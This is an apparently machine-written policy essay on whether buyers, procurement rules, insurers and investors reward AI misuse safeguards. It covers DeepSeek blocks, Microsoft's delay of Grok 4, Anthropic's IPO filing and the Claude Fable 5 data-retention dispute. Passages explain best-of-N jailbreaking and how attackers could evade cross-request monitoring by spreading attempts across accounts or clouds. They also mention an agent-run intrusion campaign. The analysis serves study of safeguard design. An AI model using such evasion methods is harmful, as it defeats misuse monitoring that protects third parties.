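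The government's interest in Mythos also suggests that misuse safeguards were not the problem. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, Anthropic announced a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials and gave some government partners access. The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. Anthropic controlled access to Mythos to prevent misuse of its hacking ability, and agencies wanted it anyway. They presumably wanted it for that ability, so they weren't rewarding Anthropic for the safeguard either.

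The dispute could still weaken misuse safeguards indirectly. After seeing the government threaten billions of dollars of a rival's revenue, developers may become reluctant to refuse officials' requests, including requests to loosen a filter. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the ban could discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse". The documents on OpenAI are slightly reassuring, because if the company's account is right, it rejected the refusal clause and still got its contract.

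### What federal purchasing rules ask for

Agencies could use purchasing rules to reward misuse safeguards without a public dispute, by declining to buy from suppliers that fail a test. But the rules that most affected AI suppliers in 2025 and 2026 mainly protect the government's own data, systems and freedom of action.

| Rule | What it requires | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | "Any lawful use" language in Pentagon AI contracts | The military's freedom to use what it buys |
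| Trump's order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Politically neutral models | Agencies from biased answers |
| FedRAMP and the Pentagon's impact levels | Secure cloud systems | Government data |
| The two supply-chain laws | Officials may exclude products that pose a security risk | Government systems |
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act | No AI from DeepSeek or its parent | Pentagon systems and contract work |

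None of these sets a minimum standard for how well a model resists requests for help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Section 3252, like the 2018 supply-chain law, is about tampering with the buyer's own systems. A chatbot could give a stranger working instructions for a pathogen without causing any military computer to malfunction, so an official who wanted to exclude its developer for that reason would need another legal basis.

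The White House budget office's general guidance comes somewhat closer. In April 2025 memos, the office told agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact purposes, such as decisions about medical care or benefits. It also told them to protect their data and avoid dependence on one vendor when buying AI. In a December 2025 memo, it told them to obtain certain documents from suppliers of language models, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's characteristics and limits. A careful official might learn something about misuse testing from these documents. But the December memo's purpose was to carry out the order on neutrality, and a supplier can provide the documents without having strong safeguards.

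The "any lawful use" clause in Hegseth's memo may even work against safeguards. It shouldn't affect filters on public versions of a model, since those don't restrict the Pentagon. But it might conflict with refusals trained into the military's own version, because a supplier whose model declines a lawful request has arguably prevented a lawful use. The clause also makes it easier for a developer that never wanted limits to sell to the Pentagon, whether or not it has done anything about bioweapons.

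A procurement rule that rewarded misuse safeguards would have to cover the developer's public products, not just the version the agency buys. GSA or the Pentagon could ask each bidder for an independent red-team result on its most capable public model, and reject bidders whose model exceeded a certain failure rate.

By August 2026, safety may have begun to affect federal business. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that the companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. The companies presumably feared losing contracts without such measures. If so, this is better evidence of purchasing pressure than any of the written rules.

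However, the measures were a response to models "breaking free", which is a different danger from a person deliberately using a model that follows instructions to cause harm. Some precautions would help with both, such as tighter control over who can run the most capable models, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies offered those. Members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". It isn't publicly known whether any company won or lost a contract over the measures. If the White House asked every supplier for the same measures, they would only set another minimum standard and give no advantage to a developer that did more.

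## How companies chose, blocked and hosted AI suppliers

Private companies rarely have to explain why they chose one AI supplier over another, but some evidence comes from security firms, cloud companies' catalogs and the documents developers give investors. Many companies blocked DeepSeek within days of its rise, mainly to protect their data. Microsoft held back a version of Grok for several weeks after testing it, which is the closest any large company came to penalizing a developer for weak safeguards.

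### The companies that blocked DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025 Bloomberg reported that "hundreds" of companies were trying to block DeepSeek. According to the version of the story in Claims Journal (2025), the figure came from Nadir Izrael, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity firm Armis, who was describing Armis's own customers. About 70% of them had asked for blocks. Netskope, which companies use to restrict the websites employees can open, said 52% of its clients were blocking DeepSeek's site entirely. The law firm Fox Rothschild had also blocked it, according to Kowatek's *‘Hundreds’ of companies are blocking DeepSeek over China data risks*.

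In The Asia Business Daily's *Hundreds of Companies Block Access to DeepSeek*, Izrael said the biggest concern was data leaking to the Chinese government. Companies also considered DeepSeek's privacy protections weak. Many of the companies that blocked DeepSeek had ties to governments, which were starting to ban it for similar reasons.

The percentages don't apply to businesses in general, because a company that pays Netskope to control its employees' web use is more likely than most to block a new website. Both security firms also benefit when customers worry about new AI tools. OECD's *Chinese AI Chatbot DeepSeek Faces Global Bans Over Privacy and Censorship Concerns* reports that over 100 companies and government agencies have banned DeepSeek because of privacy, security and political bias. A language model wrote that summary from news articles, so it adds little to Bloomberg's interviews.

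Meanwhile, employees were rushing to try the chatbot. Netskope saw DeepSeek use across its customers rise by 1,052% in 48 hours, and 48% of companies had at least some activity. Some of these may also be among the 52% that blocked the site, because a company could notice its staff using DeepSeek and then block it. Netskope also says that ChatGPT and Gemini had similar surges, which faded as companies added controls or employees lost interest. Some of the blocking was therefore probably routine caution about a new AI tool, though the concern about Beijing was specific to DeepSeek.

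The timing makes misuse an unlikely motive for the blocks. Only one red-team report, KELA's, was out when Bloomberg published its story, and few people had heard of it. Later reports may have given companies that read them another reason to keep the blocks they had already decided on.

A company's block on DeepSeek's chatbot also does nothing to stop catastrophic misuse, since a criminal can still open the website at home. The companies gave up little by blocking it, because the chatbot was free and their staff had plenty of alternatives. DeepSeek can't have lost much revenue from the blocks in the short run, though it may have lost some future corporate customers.

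### Microsoft banned the app and sold the model

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not allow its employees to use DeepSeek's app. He cited "data going back to China" and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda, Alper reported for Reuters. Microsoft also kept the app out of its app store. *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft blocked DeepSeek app for employees* (Gülen, 2025) gives the date of the testimony as 8 May 2025, more than three months after the first red-team reports. Smith could have cited those reports, but Alper and Gülen describe only concerns about data and propaganda.

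By then Microsoft had put DeepSeek's R1 model in Azure AI Foundry, the catalog from which its cloud customers rent models to build into their own software. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to test and deploy R1, and they did so unusually quickly, according to Warren (2025) in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Kowatek notes that Microsoft and other large American cloud companies began offering DeepSeek in the same week that many businesses were blocking it.

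Microsoft's decisions to ban the app and host the model are consistent if it was mainly worried about data. The app sends prompts to China, but a model on Microsoft's own servers doesn't. Hosting the model doesn't by itself remove political bias, because the bias is in the model's answers. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Microsoft Bans Employees From Using ‘Chinese Propaganda’ Chatbot*, Smith said Microsoft's engineers had dissected the open R1 model, so the company evidently considered it separately from the app.

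R1's weak refusals remain when a cloud company hosts it, but the company can add filters and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. R1 on Azure could therefore be harder to misuse than a copy on someone's own computer. But R1's parameters were already free to download, so a cloud company that refused to host them would have inconvenienced its own customers without keeping the model from attackers. Cloud companies therefore had an excuse for hosting R1 that they wouldn't have for a closed model such as Grok 4, which they could offer only by agreement with its developer.

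Use of DeepSeek's models on other companies' servers grew rapidly, which showed that business developers accepted this arrangement. An open-weight model on a trusted server does well on almost everything a buyer considers. It tends to be cheap, it refuses fewer requests, and the customer's data stays out of China, which lowers the customer's expected loss. A company that runs the model on its own machines also avoids having a developer monitor its prompts.

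### Microsoft's delay of Grok 4

Microsoft treated Grok more cautiously, despite its early enthusiasm. On 19 May 2025 it added Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini to its catalog with a two-week free preview, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025). Musk appeared during Nadella's keynote at the company's developer conference, and Warren reports that Nadella had pushed to have the models ready for the opening day.

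xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, days after Grok had praised Hitler on X. Those posts worried people inside Microsoft, which was preparing to sell the new model. Its staff spent July red-teaming Grok 4, and a source called some of the first reports "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on the day they come out. For Grok 4 it planned a private preview instead of opening the model to all its cloud customers.

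The delay lasted between four and twelve weeks. Warren described the private preview on 7 August, 29 days after xAI released the model, and Microsoft had announced that anyone could use it by 29 September, 82 days after the release. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* suggests that the testing period may have been a response to Grok's earlier erratic behavior.

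In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft described a month of safety work with xAI and said that a content filter would be on by default. This is a fairly direct case of a reseller's concerns leading to stronger safeguards in the version it sold, though the filter did not apply to the public Grok app.

| Model | When Microsoft offered it | Assessment or conditions |
|---|---|---|
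| DeepSeek R1 | Week of 27 January 2025 | Unusually fast testing and launch |
| Grok 3 | 19 May 2025 | Free preview for two weeks |
| Grok 4 | Open to all cloud customers by 29 September 2025, after a private preview | "Less aligned" than other models Microsoft sold directly; filter on by default |
| Grok 4.3 | On sale with a warning | "Less safe" than other models Microsoft sold directly |

Whether the delay counts as a buyer penalty depends on what Microsoft found. Nobody has published the "very ugly" reports, and that phrase could equally describe slurs or help with a weapon. Microsoft's catalog entry, *Grok 4*, says more specifically that the model had a higher risk of producing harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than other models Microsoft sold directly. A jailbreak can get a model to write hate speech or explain how to make a toxin, so low resistance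 to jailbreaks is a weakness in misuse safeguards even if Microsoft mostly feared another Hitler scandal.

The comparison with R1 suggests that the scandal mattered more than the test scores. R1's safeguards were weak too, yet Microsoft rushed it into the catalog. Microsoft's testers can't have read Cisco's report before the launch, but a weakness that outsiders found so cheaply should have been easy for them to find. But Grok's problem had been widely reported, unlike DeepSeek's. A cloud company that sells a chatbot a few weeks after the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" risks its reputation, whatever the red-team results.

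The penalty was also temporary, and xAI didn't have to match its competitors to end it. Microsoft kept selling Grok 4 while telling customers that it was less aligned than the alternatives, and did the same with a later version. In *Grok 4.3*, Microsoft warns of higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content, content that glorifies self-harm, and successful jailbreak attacks, and includes a chart showing how much higher the jailbreak risk is. Like GSA, Microsoft seems to have wanted Grok to meet a minimum standard, which a model with added filters could do even if it remained the weakest in the catalog.

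Microsoft's warnings give buyers safety information that most of them lack. A purchasing manager who knows nothing about red-teaming can read on the order page that Grok is less safe than the other models offered there. This is close to the label that economists who study credence goods would recommend. Comparing sales of Grok on Azure with sales of similarly priced models that carry no warning would give unusually good evidence of how businesses use such information. Even then, a buyer might avoid Grok to protect itself rather than the public, because a jailbroken customer-service bot could insult its customers.

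### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic had more reason than most developers to explain how safety affected its sales. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the form an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form it calls consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected" by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

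This legal form gives the seller a duty to consider H, the harm to outsiders in the earlier model. Shareholders know when they invest that the company may spend money on protecting outsiders. But the duty doesn't make customers pay for that protection, and the directors still decide how much weight to give outsiders.

Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that people could use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also said that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that the harm to its reputation could be significant however the court cases end.

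Anthropic also warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It evidently didn't think that every important customer or official wanted more concern for safety. Like SpaceX's warning about Grok, though, this describes a risk the company saw rather than a backlash that had happened. The customers Anthropic feared losing over its dispute with the Pentagon would also be leaving because of the government's hostility, not because they disliked filters on bioweapons questions.

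In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, including by downplaying the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier model development only if the whole industry did. If this reading is right, the company didn't expect investors to pay more for a developer that makes expensive sacrifices alone. But this is one reader's interpretation, and the filing is weak evidence of Anthropic's ideals because it is a legal document written to avoid lawsuits.

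Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". This is plausible for safety work that protects the customer, but much less so for filters that protect only third parties.

As Anthropic prepared to publish its IPO filing, it told customers that its new models would interrupt them less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and biology and medical interventions would also fall. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Anthropic's announcement shows that the developer best known for safety expected to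 win customers by making its safeguards less noticeable. It isn't evidence that those safeguards were weaker, because Anthropic could reduce false alarms without making its models easier to misuse.

### Whether Anthropic's growth shows that safety sells

People who argue that the market rewards safety often point to Anthropic. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Prioritizes Safety, Leads Enterprise AI Race* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on renting language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The State of AI reports that by early June 2026 more than a thousand businesses were each spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, and that eight of the ten largest American companies were customers.

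The same Whalesbook figures point to another explanation. In coding, Anthropic's share was 54% and OpenAI's 21%, a much wider gap than in the market as a whole. If coding made up a fraction c of all the spending, and the shares measure the same kind of spending, then the shares outside coding were

Anthropic: (40 − 54c) / (1 − c)

OpenAI: (27 − 21c) / (1 − c)

The two companies' shares outside coding are equal when c is about 0.39. If coding accounted for half of the spending, Anthropic would have had 26% of the rest and OpenAI 33%. If it accounted for a quarter, Anthropic would still have led outside coding, by 35% to 29%. So Anthropic's overall lead may have come entirely from coding, depending on how much of the spending went to it. A reputation for preventing bioweapons misuse should help at least as much with hospitals and universities as with software teams.

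Another explanation, from Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), is that Anthropic's lead came largely from its early focus on business customers. Anthropic began that focus and its safety work at around the same time, so their effects can't be separated using overall revenue. The executives in the a16z survey cited improving capabilities, which supports the explanations that don't involve safeguards.

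A change in Anthropic's safety policy provides a rough test of whether customers were paying for the company's pause commitment. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that an outside grade of the policy fell to "weak" and then fell again in October 2025. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause development under certain conditions with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that month and $965 billion by early June. If customers had been paying for the commitment, its removal should have hurt sales, and investors should have noticed.

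The test is weak. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in the same week and got a lot of publicity as a principled company, so many customers probably heard about the refusal and not the policy change. Also, a commitment to pause isn't a misuse safeguard, and Anthropic kept its filters. A business might have cared only about the filters. Still, the lower grade was public throughout, and the company's growth didn't visibly suffer.

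Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though only by the company's own standards. Revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz, using a slightly lower early figure, puts the increase from the previous quarter at 45%, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

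The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but Rijo attributes this to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. The loss is therefore not a sign that customers were leaving. Revenue is a better measure of demand, and Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who paid according to use. They can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end if they find something better.

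Mowshowitz suggests several causes for the slowdown, including customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's recent Opus models, the impressiveness of OpenAI's Astra, and a possible summer dip in business use. He also mentions Claude Fable's data-retention rule, which Anthropic discusses in its filing. Only the retention rule relates to misuse safeguards, and it would have driven customers away. Kedrosky expects growth to slow further as what he calls the coding era ends, which again implies that coding was the main source of the earlier growth.

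Astra's success is also evidence against the opposite claim, that customers always leave when safeguards are strict. OpenAI had warned that the model's protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and customers seem to have used it anyway. Astra came out late in the quarter, so it can't explain much of the slowdown by itself, but its success suggests that customers will tolerate a good deal of friction from a capable enough model, just as they will tolerate poor test results from a cheap and capable one.

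### Claude's part in SpaceX's AI income

SpaceX's finances are even harder to use as evidence. The company owns xAI, but it also makes money by renting out computing power, which doesn't depend on Grok's popularity. Anthropic, one of its largest customers, was reportedly paying it about $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs through 2029, according to The State of AI. The Implicator later put the amount at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

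The earlier figure alone comes to $15 billion a year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a June reconstruction of Anthropic's finances, says that a competitor's filing, apparently SpaceX's, revealed Anthropic's largest known contract. SpaceX's total AI income is a poor measure of demand for Grok because it includes money that Claude's customers paid to Anthropic and Anthropic passed on to SpaceX. That income could even rise if users moved from Grok to Claude.

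For Grok's own popularity, the app data and the federal inventory are better guides, and both showed modest use by the middle of 2026.

The contract also makes Anthropic a large customer of SpaceX, whose chatbot, Grok, has much weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own. Anthropic rents SpaceX's machines and doesn't use Grok, so it isn't endorsing the model, but its payments help support a competitor it might be expected to disapprove of. Anthropic needed computing power so urgently that it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in a single quarter, and few suppliers can provide that much. If the developer most associated with AI safety chooses a supplier by availability, an ordinary company is unlikely to choose its chatbot by the supplier's record on bioweapons.

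### What insurance could add to the price

Insurers could make buyers take harm to outsiders into account even if they don't care about it. If a developer with weak safeguards had to pay a higher premium, it would have to charge its customers more. Unlike a purchasing department, an insurer has the staff to examine a developer's filters and monitoring, and it loses money if it judges them badly.

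The main obstacle is the size of the potential loss. Anthropic warned in its filing that the loss from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover (quoted by Nolan). An insurer has no reason to include in its premium the part of a loss it can't cover.

In the example of suppliers A and B, B's weak safeguards added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs outsiders $100 billion. Suppose B is liable for the whole amount but insurers will cover only the first $20 billion, roughly Trout's estimate of the most they could manage. The added risk then costs insurers an expected $20 million a year instead of $100 million. Spread over B's 2,000 customers, that adds $10,000 a year to the price each one pays, before the insurers' own costs and profit.

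Each customer was $22,000 better off with B, so it would still save $12,000 by staying. Insurance at this price would reduce the advantage of weak safeguards by nearly half without changing anyone's choice. To change it, the insurer would have to refuse to cover B or charge more than twice the expected loss, which is plausible for a risk that nobody knows how to estimate. A refusal would matter most if B's customers or lenders insisted on insurance, because B would then have to improve its safeguards to stay in business.

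## Business customers' resistance to misuse monitoring of Claude Fable 5

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic began storing business customers' text to detect misuse of Claude Fable 5, and some companies with confidential data held off using the model. Twelve weeks later, Anthropic announced a different arrangement. Because the safeguard changed while the model stayed much the same, this is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how buyers respond to safeguards.

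### Why Anthropic began storing prompts

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an AI company does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms like this because a supplier can't leak text it doesn't have or hand it to a court. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it would keep every prompt and output for 30 days on every platform that offered the models.

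The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) that built Claude into their own software, used its coding tool or accessed it through a cloud provider. These organizations could keep ZDR on older Claude models.

Anthropic wanted the text because some attacks are invisible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each variation has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

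1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a filter stops 99.5% of attempts. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 78% chance of success. If the developer notices the pattern and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to under 10%. Counting blocked requests might catch a clumsy attacker without storing any text, but an attacker who spreads the attempts over several accounts is harder to spot unless the developer can compare the text of the requests.

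Other attacks consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. An operation that Anthropic documented in September targeted about 50 organizations. In that operation, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

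Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff could not read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years and deleted everything else after 30 days.

### The companies that held back

Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using Fable 5. According to Okemwa's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, the company feared that employees would put customer data or company secrets into prompts and that a flagged conversation could then expose the material to a rival. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that it was unclear whether Microsoft's lawyers would eventually approve the model.

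Microsoft had other reasons to use less Claude. It was already canceling employees' licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and moving those employees to its own GitHub Copilot. As with DeepSeek, Microsoft was stricter about its own data than about what it would sell. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sold Fable 5 to customers from the first day, though it left the model off by default for business plans and told administrators about the 30-day storage (GitHub, 2026).

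Banks, hospitals and law firms had more trouble than most. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal audit rules. Some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, is also subject to rules on who may see it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that regulated companies had been unable to adopt the models, partly because storing the data would violate the GDPR. That probably overstates the legal problem, since the GDPR covers personal data and doesn't forbid all storage of it, but compliance departments often refuse permission when they are unsure.

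*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no number. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic. A testing organization is very unlikely to oppose scrutiny of AI, so its refusal suggests that people could object to the data storage alone.

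In September, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies were also restricting their use of advanced models because they feared that developers would train on their intellectual property. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relies on reporting by The Information, traces this fear to Anthropic's June change. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data by default.

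No figure for lost or delayed sales appears to be public. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, although the June rule applied for two of the three months. A company that refused Fable 5 could keep paying for an older Claude model, so Anthropic may have lost only the difference in spending. Sales figures are also harder to interpret because US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 in June, and because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time as it changed the storage rule.

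### How the new systems work

OpenAI saw a chance to compete and promised on 19 August that business customers could keep zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that other recent models had required customers to let the developer keep sensitive text.

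The customer's text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys held by the customer. In both versions, OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how severe it seems. OpenAI can use that to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and may choose to show OpenAI some of the text, for example to appeal. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because American law requires companies to report them.)

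The next day, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let businesses hold the required records themselves. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-security group had spent months on the design, so the work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may have hurried Anthropic but can't have been the only cause of the change.

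With EFS, copies of prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, a record that contains none of the original text. The customer's security team collects the record, looks up the conversations in the customer's storage and decides whether anything is wrong, so no Anthropic employee needs to read them.

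| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company for customers of Amazon or Google | Customer's own cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets the type and severity |
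| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

Neither system is quite the same as having no records. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes where a mandatory copy is stored from whether one exists. A hacker can steal a copy from a bank's cloud account, and a court might order the bank to produce it. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court made the company preserve chats it would normally have deleted. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because OpenAI had never kept their chats. The developers' software must also be able to read the text to scan it, so a promise that no employee can see the text is narrower than it may sound.

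### Rollout and the gap in detection

EFS began reaching its first customers on Monday 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026). Two days later, Pogorelec described it as a public beta that worked directly through Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

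Under the June rule, which is still the default, Fable customers' text is stored for at least 30 days unless they have a special arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. On 1 September, Anthropic began letting eligible businesses use Fable with full zero data retention (ZDR) until EFS was ready for them. In late November, this option was still open for their internal software.

During that interval, Anthropic gave up the safeguard it had called essential in August. Its filters still checked each request, but by Anthropic's own reasoning they can't detect an attack spread over many requests. Monitoring of eligible customers was therefore weaker for nearly three months, and it remains weaker for those still waiting for EFS. Anthropic limited the risk by choosing which companies qualified, and it can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

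It is harder to judge whether EFS will detect as much as the June rule. Anthropic calls EFS state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. It should improve on ordinary ZDR, since it connects requests that older systems examined one at a time. A bank's security team may also be better than Anthropic's reviewers at telling a stolen login from an employee working late.

But the customer may be a poor judge of its own conduct. If a company's managers were using Claude to plan an attack, an alert sent only to the company would warn the attackers. OpenAI's system handles this better in principle, because OpenAI also receives a limited signal. Anthropic says its enforcement systems apply to all traffic, but it is unclear from its announcement of EFS what, if anything, Anthropic learns from a Safety Case.

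An attacker could also divide the work between several companies' accounts. Amazon and Google run the safeguards for customers who reach Claude through some of their services, and the data stays in each provider's environment. It is unclear whether anyone could connect the parts of an attack split across clouds. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed the length of the scanning window, so outsiders can't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

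In early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper. Until red-teamers test the old and new systems with the same attacks, the claim that detection is as good as before rests on the developers' word.

### A penalty for the safeguard or an objection to storage

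People who doubt that the market rewards safety can give a simple account of this case. Anthropic strengthened a safeguard, customers stayed away, a rival advertised that it would not do the same, and Anthropic retreated within three months. In the August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business over it, "especially if competitors do not follow". Willing concludes that business customers had begun to influence how developers design their safety systems.

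The part about OpenAI is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had not dropped a safeguard. It had never required its zero data retention (ZDR) customers to give up ZDR, and it was adding a system to monitor them across requests. Its November documentation says it can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after written notice. Its staff may then read flagged text if OpenAI considers this necessary to prevent severe harm. A company that moved to OpenAI would therefore not have escaped monitoring altogether. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how many companies moved, and Nvidia and Palantir were worried about its models too.

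The alternative explanation is that companies accepted monitoring but objected to handing over their data. Help Net Security makes the strong claim that customers never objected to review itself, only to who did it. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said EFS gave the bank "exactly what we asked for", with the records in the bank's own environment while Anthropic ran the detection. Banks that disliked monitoring itself would have had little reason to spend months designing a better version, or to staff a queue of alerts and pay for storage.

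This evidence comes largely from Anthropic, which had an incentive to publish praise from satisfied customers. Companies that wanted no monitoring would have been less likely to join the design work, and some that joined may have accepted monitoring as a condition of getting Fable. Help Net Security notes that the 100 companies were a self-selected group of large buyers.

Still, the objection to storage explains more of what happened. If Anthropic had kept everyone's prompts for 30 days for an unrelated purpose, such as improving its billing, Microsoft would still have feared exposure to a competitor, the law firms would still have had privileged documents on someone else's servers, and the ARC Prize Foundation would still have withheld its questions. If Anthropic had instead scanned the traffic from the start without keeping it, most of the known complaints would have disappeared.

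That doesn't mean the companies would pay to protect outsiders. EFS looks for stolen logins and for agents that break into databases without permission, both of which can hurt the customer directly. A bank that wants this protection gets detection of bioweapons work in the same package. In the earlier model, monitoring reduces L, the buyer's own expected loss, and any reduction in H comes at no extra cost.

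Customers penalized the version of the safeguard that gave Anthropic's own investigators the most data. This suggests that a developer planning its next safeguard should leave the data with the customer, even if that makes detection somewhat worse. A better test of what customers want will come when Anthropic ends the temporary ZDR arrangement. If they turn on EFS and keep using Fable, their complaint was about who holds the data. If many leave for a supplier that doesn't monitor across requests, they objected to the monitoring itself.

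### Requests blocked by mistake

Monitoring mostly bothers lawyers and compliance staff, while employees who use the model are bothered by blocked requests. Willing reports that Anthropic, when it released Fable 5.1, said it was responding to complaints about price, safeguards and data retention.

At launch, Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a few users may have been interrupted much more often. In a hypothetical 1,000 sessions, 50 involve biology or security work, and the filters intervene in 50 sessions overall. If half of those interventions fall on the biologists and security staff, they are interrupted in half of their sessions, and everyone else in fewer than 3%.

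Most interruptions are bound to be mistakes, because attackers are rare. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filters interrupt 5% of sessions, then out of every 10,000 sessions they stop 500, at least 499 of which are harmless. The filters may still be worth having if the one attack they might stop would be terrible enough, but the harmless users are interrupted for protection that mostly benefits other people.

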